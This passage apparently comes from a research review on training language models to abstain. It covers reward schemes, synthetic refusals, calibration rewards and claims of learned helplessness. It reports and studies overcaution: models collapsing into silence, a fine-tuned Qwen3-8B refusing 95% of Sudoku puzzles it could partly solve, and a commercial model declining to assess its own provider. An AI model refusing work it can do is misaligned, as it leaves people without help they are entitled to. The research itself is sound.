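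Arora and colleagues prove that the expected gradient does not vanish when a model almost always abstains, but a sampled group that contains only abstentions still provides no gradient. In the maze, with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, runs with 16 or 32 rollouts per update collapsed, while runs with 64 kept some successes. For language models, they trained a single model with several abstention rewards and added an instruction to each problem that described how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 79.1% when told to always attempt an answer and 8.9% when told to avoid guessing, while its success rate was only 3.1 points lower with the cautious instruction.

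Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by removing the option to abstain during training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence $k$. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-k)^2.$$

After training, a program withholds answers whose confidence falls below the threshold. The weight $\alpha$ must exceed 1. With $\alpha=0$, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence receives an average reward of 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% receives 1. Arora and colleagues tested an existing method with a weight of exactly 1. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then declined, while its calibration kept improving.

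A model that never abstains to begin with has to be given examples of abstaining. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value. Without a prompt that invited refusals, the refusal rate was 0% at every difficulty level, even where Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the puzzles wrong.

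They then trained two Qwen3 models with rewards of +1 for right answers, 0 for refusals and −1 for wrong answers. In a second version, they also made a synthetic refusal from each failed attempt. They removed the final answer, inserted a sentence admitting failure and had the model summarize what it had tried. They added this refusal to the batch alongside the original failure. The table gives the shares of right answers, refusals and wrong answers.

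| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7%, 13.9%, 26.4% | 63.3%, 7.9%, 28.9% |
| Rewards only | 62.7%, 0.5%, 36.8% | 68.2%, 24.6%, 7.2% |
| Rewards and synthetic refusals | 61.0%, 37.2%, 1.8% | 67.3%, 32.5%, 0.3% |

The untrained models refused 13.9% and 7.9% of the time here, which conflicts with the 0% in the first experiment. The paper does not explain the difference, so refusals were probably rare rather than absent. Rewards alone still did not make refusals more common in the smaller model, but adding synthetic refusals worked for both models.

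Adding synthetic refusals to a group of all wrong answers also breaks the tie between their rewards. The refusals reproduce the 50% threshold. They get a positive advantage if the group has more wrong answers than right ones, because its average reward is then negative, and a negative advantage if right answers are in the majority.

Examples of refusing can also teach a model to give up too often. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of correct solutions and valid refusals, then tested it on Sudoku puzzles, which were not in the training data. The fine-tuned model refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none, although the original model had solved 47%. The version trained with rewards and synthetic refusals solved 46%.

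### Claims of learned helplessness

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, uses "learned incapacity" to mean a model's habit of withholding answers it could give. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation with an unnamed commercial model. Lee labelled each turn as a refusal, a normal answer or a description of the model's own role, and compared the labels across topics. The model analysed other companies' prospects in detail but declined to judge its own provider, often citing a lack of access to internal documents.

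This comparison shows that the model was selective, but not why. Lee chose conversations that contained this kind of selective refusal, so they cannot show how common it is. Assessing a market for start-ups is also a different task from judging a provider's conduct. The study had no pre-RLHF copy of the model for comparison, so it does not meet the evidence standard described in the previous section, and Lee makes no causal claim.

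A reward that favours refusal on certain topics would be enough to produce the pattern. Lee's own explanation is that RLHF gives answers on sensitive topics a low reward. If so, the model controls its reward, unlike a yoked dog, and gets more of it by refusing. An instruction hidden in the prompt could also explain the refusals without any training.

*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) reports learned helplessness in simulated agents that faced threats, pursued goals and formed alliances. Each agent predicted the reward of every available action and usually chose the one with the highest prediction. One of the actions was "helplessness", for cases in which the downsides of every other option seemed too great. Hu compared three levels of threat, with 200 runs of 1,500 steps for each type of agent.

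Agents whose reward depended on dominance averaged 15.2% helplessness under severe threats and showed none under milder ones. Agents rewarded for helping others never showed it. In another 1,000 runs with dominance-rewarded agents under severe threats, 704 agents averaged 20% helplessness and the other 296 averaged 0.4%, although all faced the same conditions. Hu attributes the split to the random order of early events.

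The experiment varied how dangerous the threats were, but the agents' actions affected their outcomes at every level of danger. It had no yoked group and no later test in a safer world, so it cannot show that inactivity came from a loss of control or outlasted the danger. The agents became inactive when they expected every alternative to be worse. The same logic applies to a model that abstains when its chance of success is below $c$.

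The silent model trained by Che and colleagues is more like a helpless animal, because it stopped answering questions it could still answer. But its rewards always depended on its answers, and the control run showed that the silence came from penalties on other questions. A test for helplessness would need a yoked pair in which both copies can abstain, and in which attempts and abstentions carry the same penalty. Under the policy-gradient rule, the yoked copy should then only drift. If yoked copies consistently abstained more than copies trained without rewards, a reward for refusing could not be the cause.
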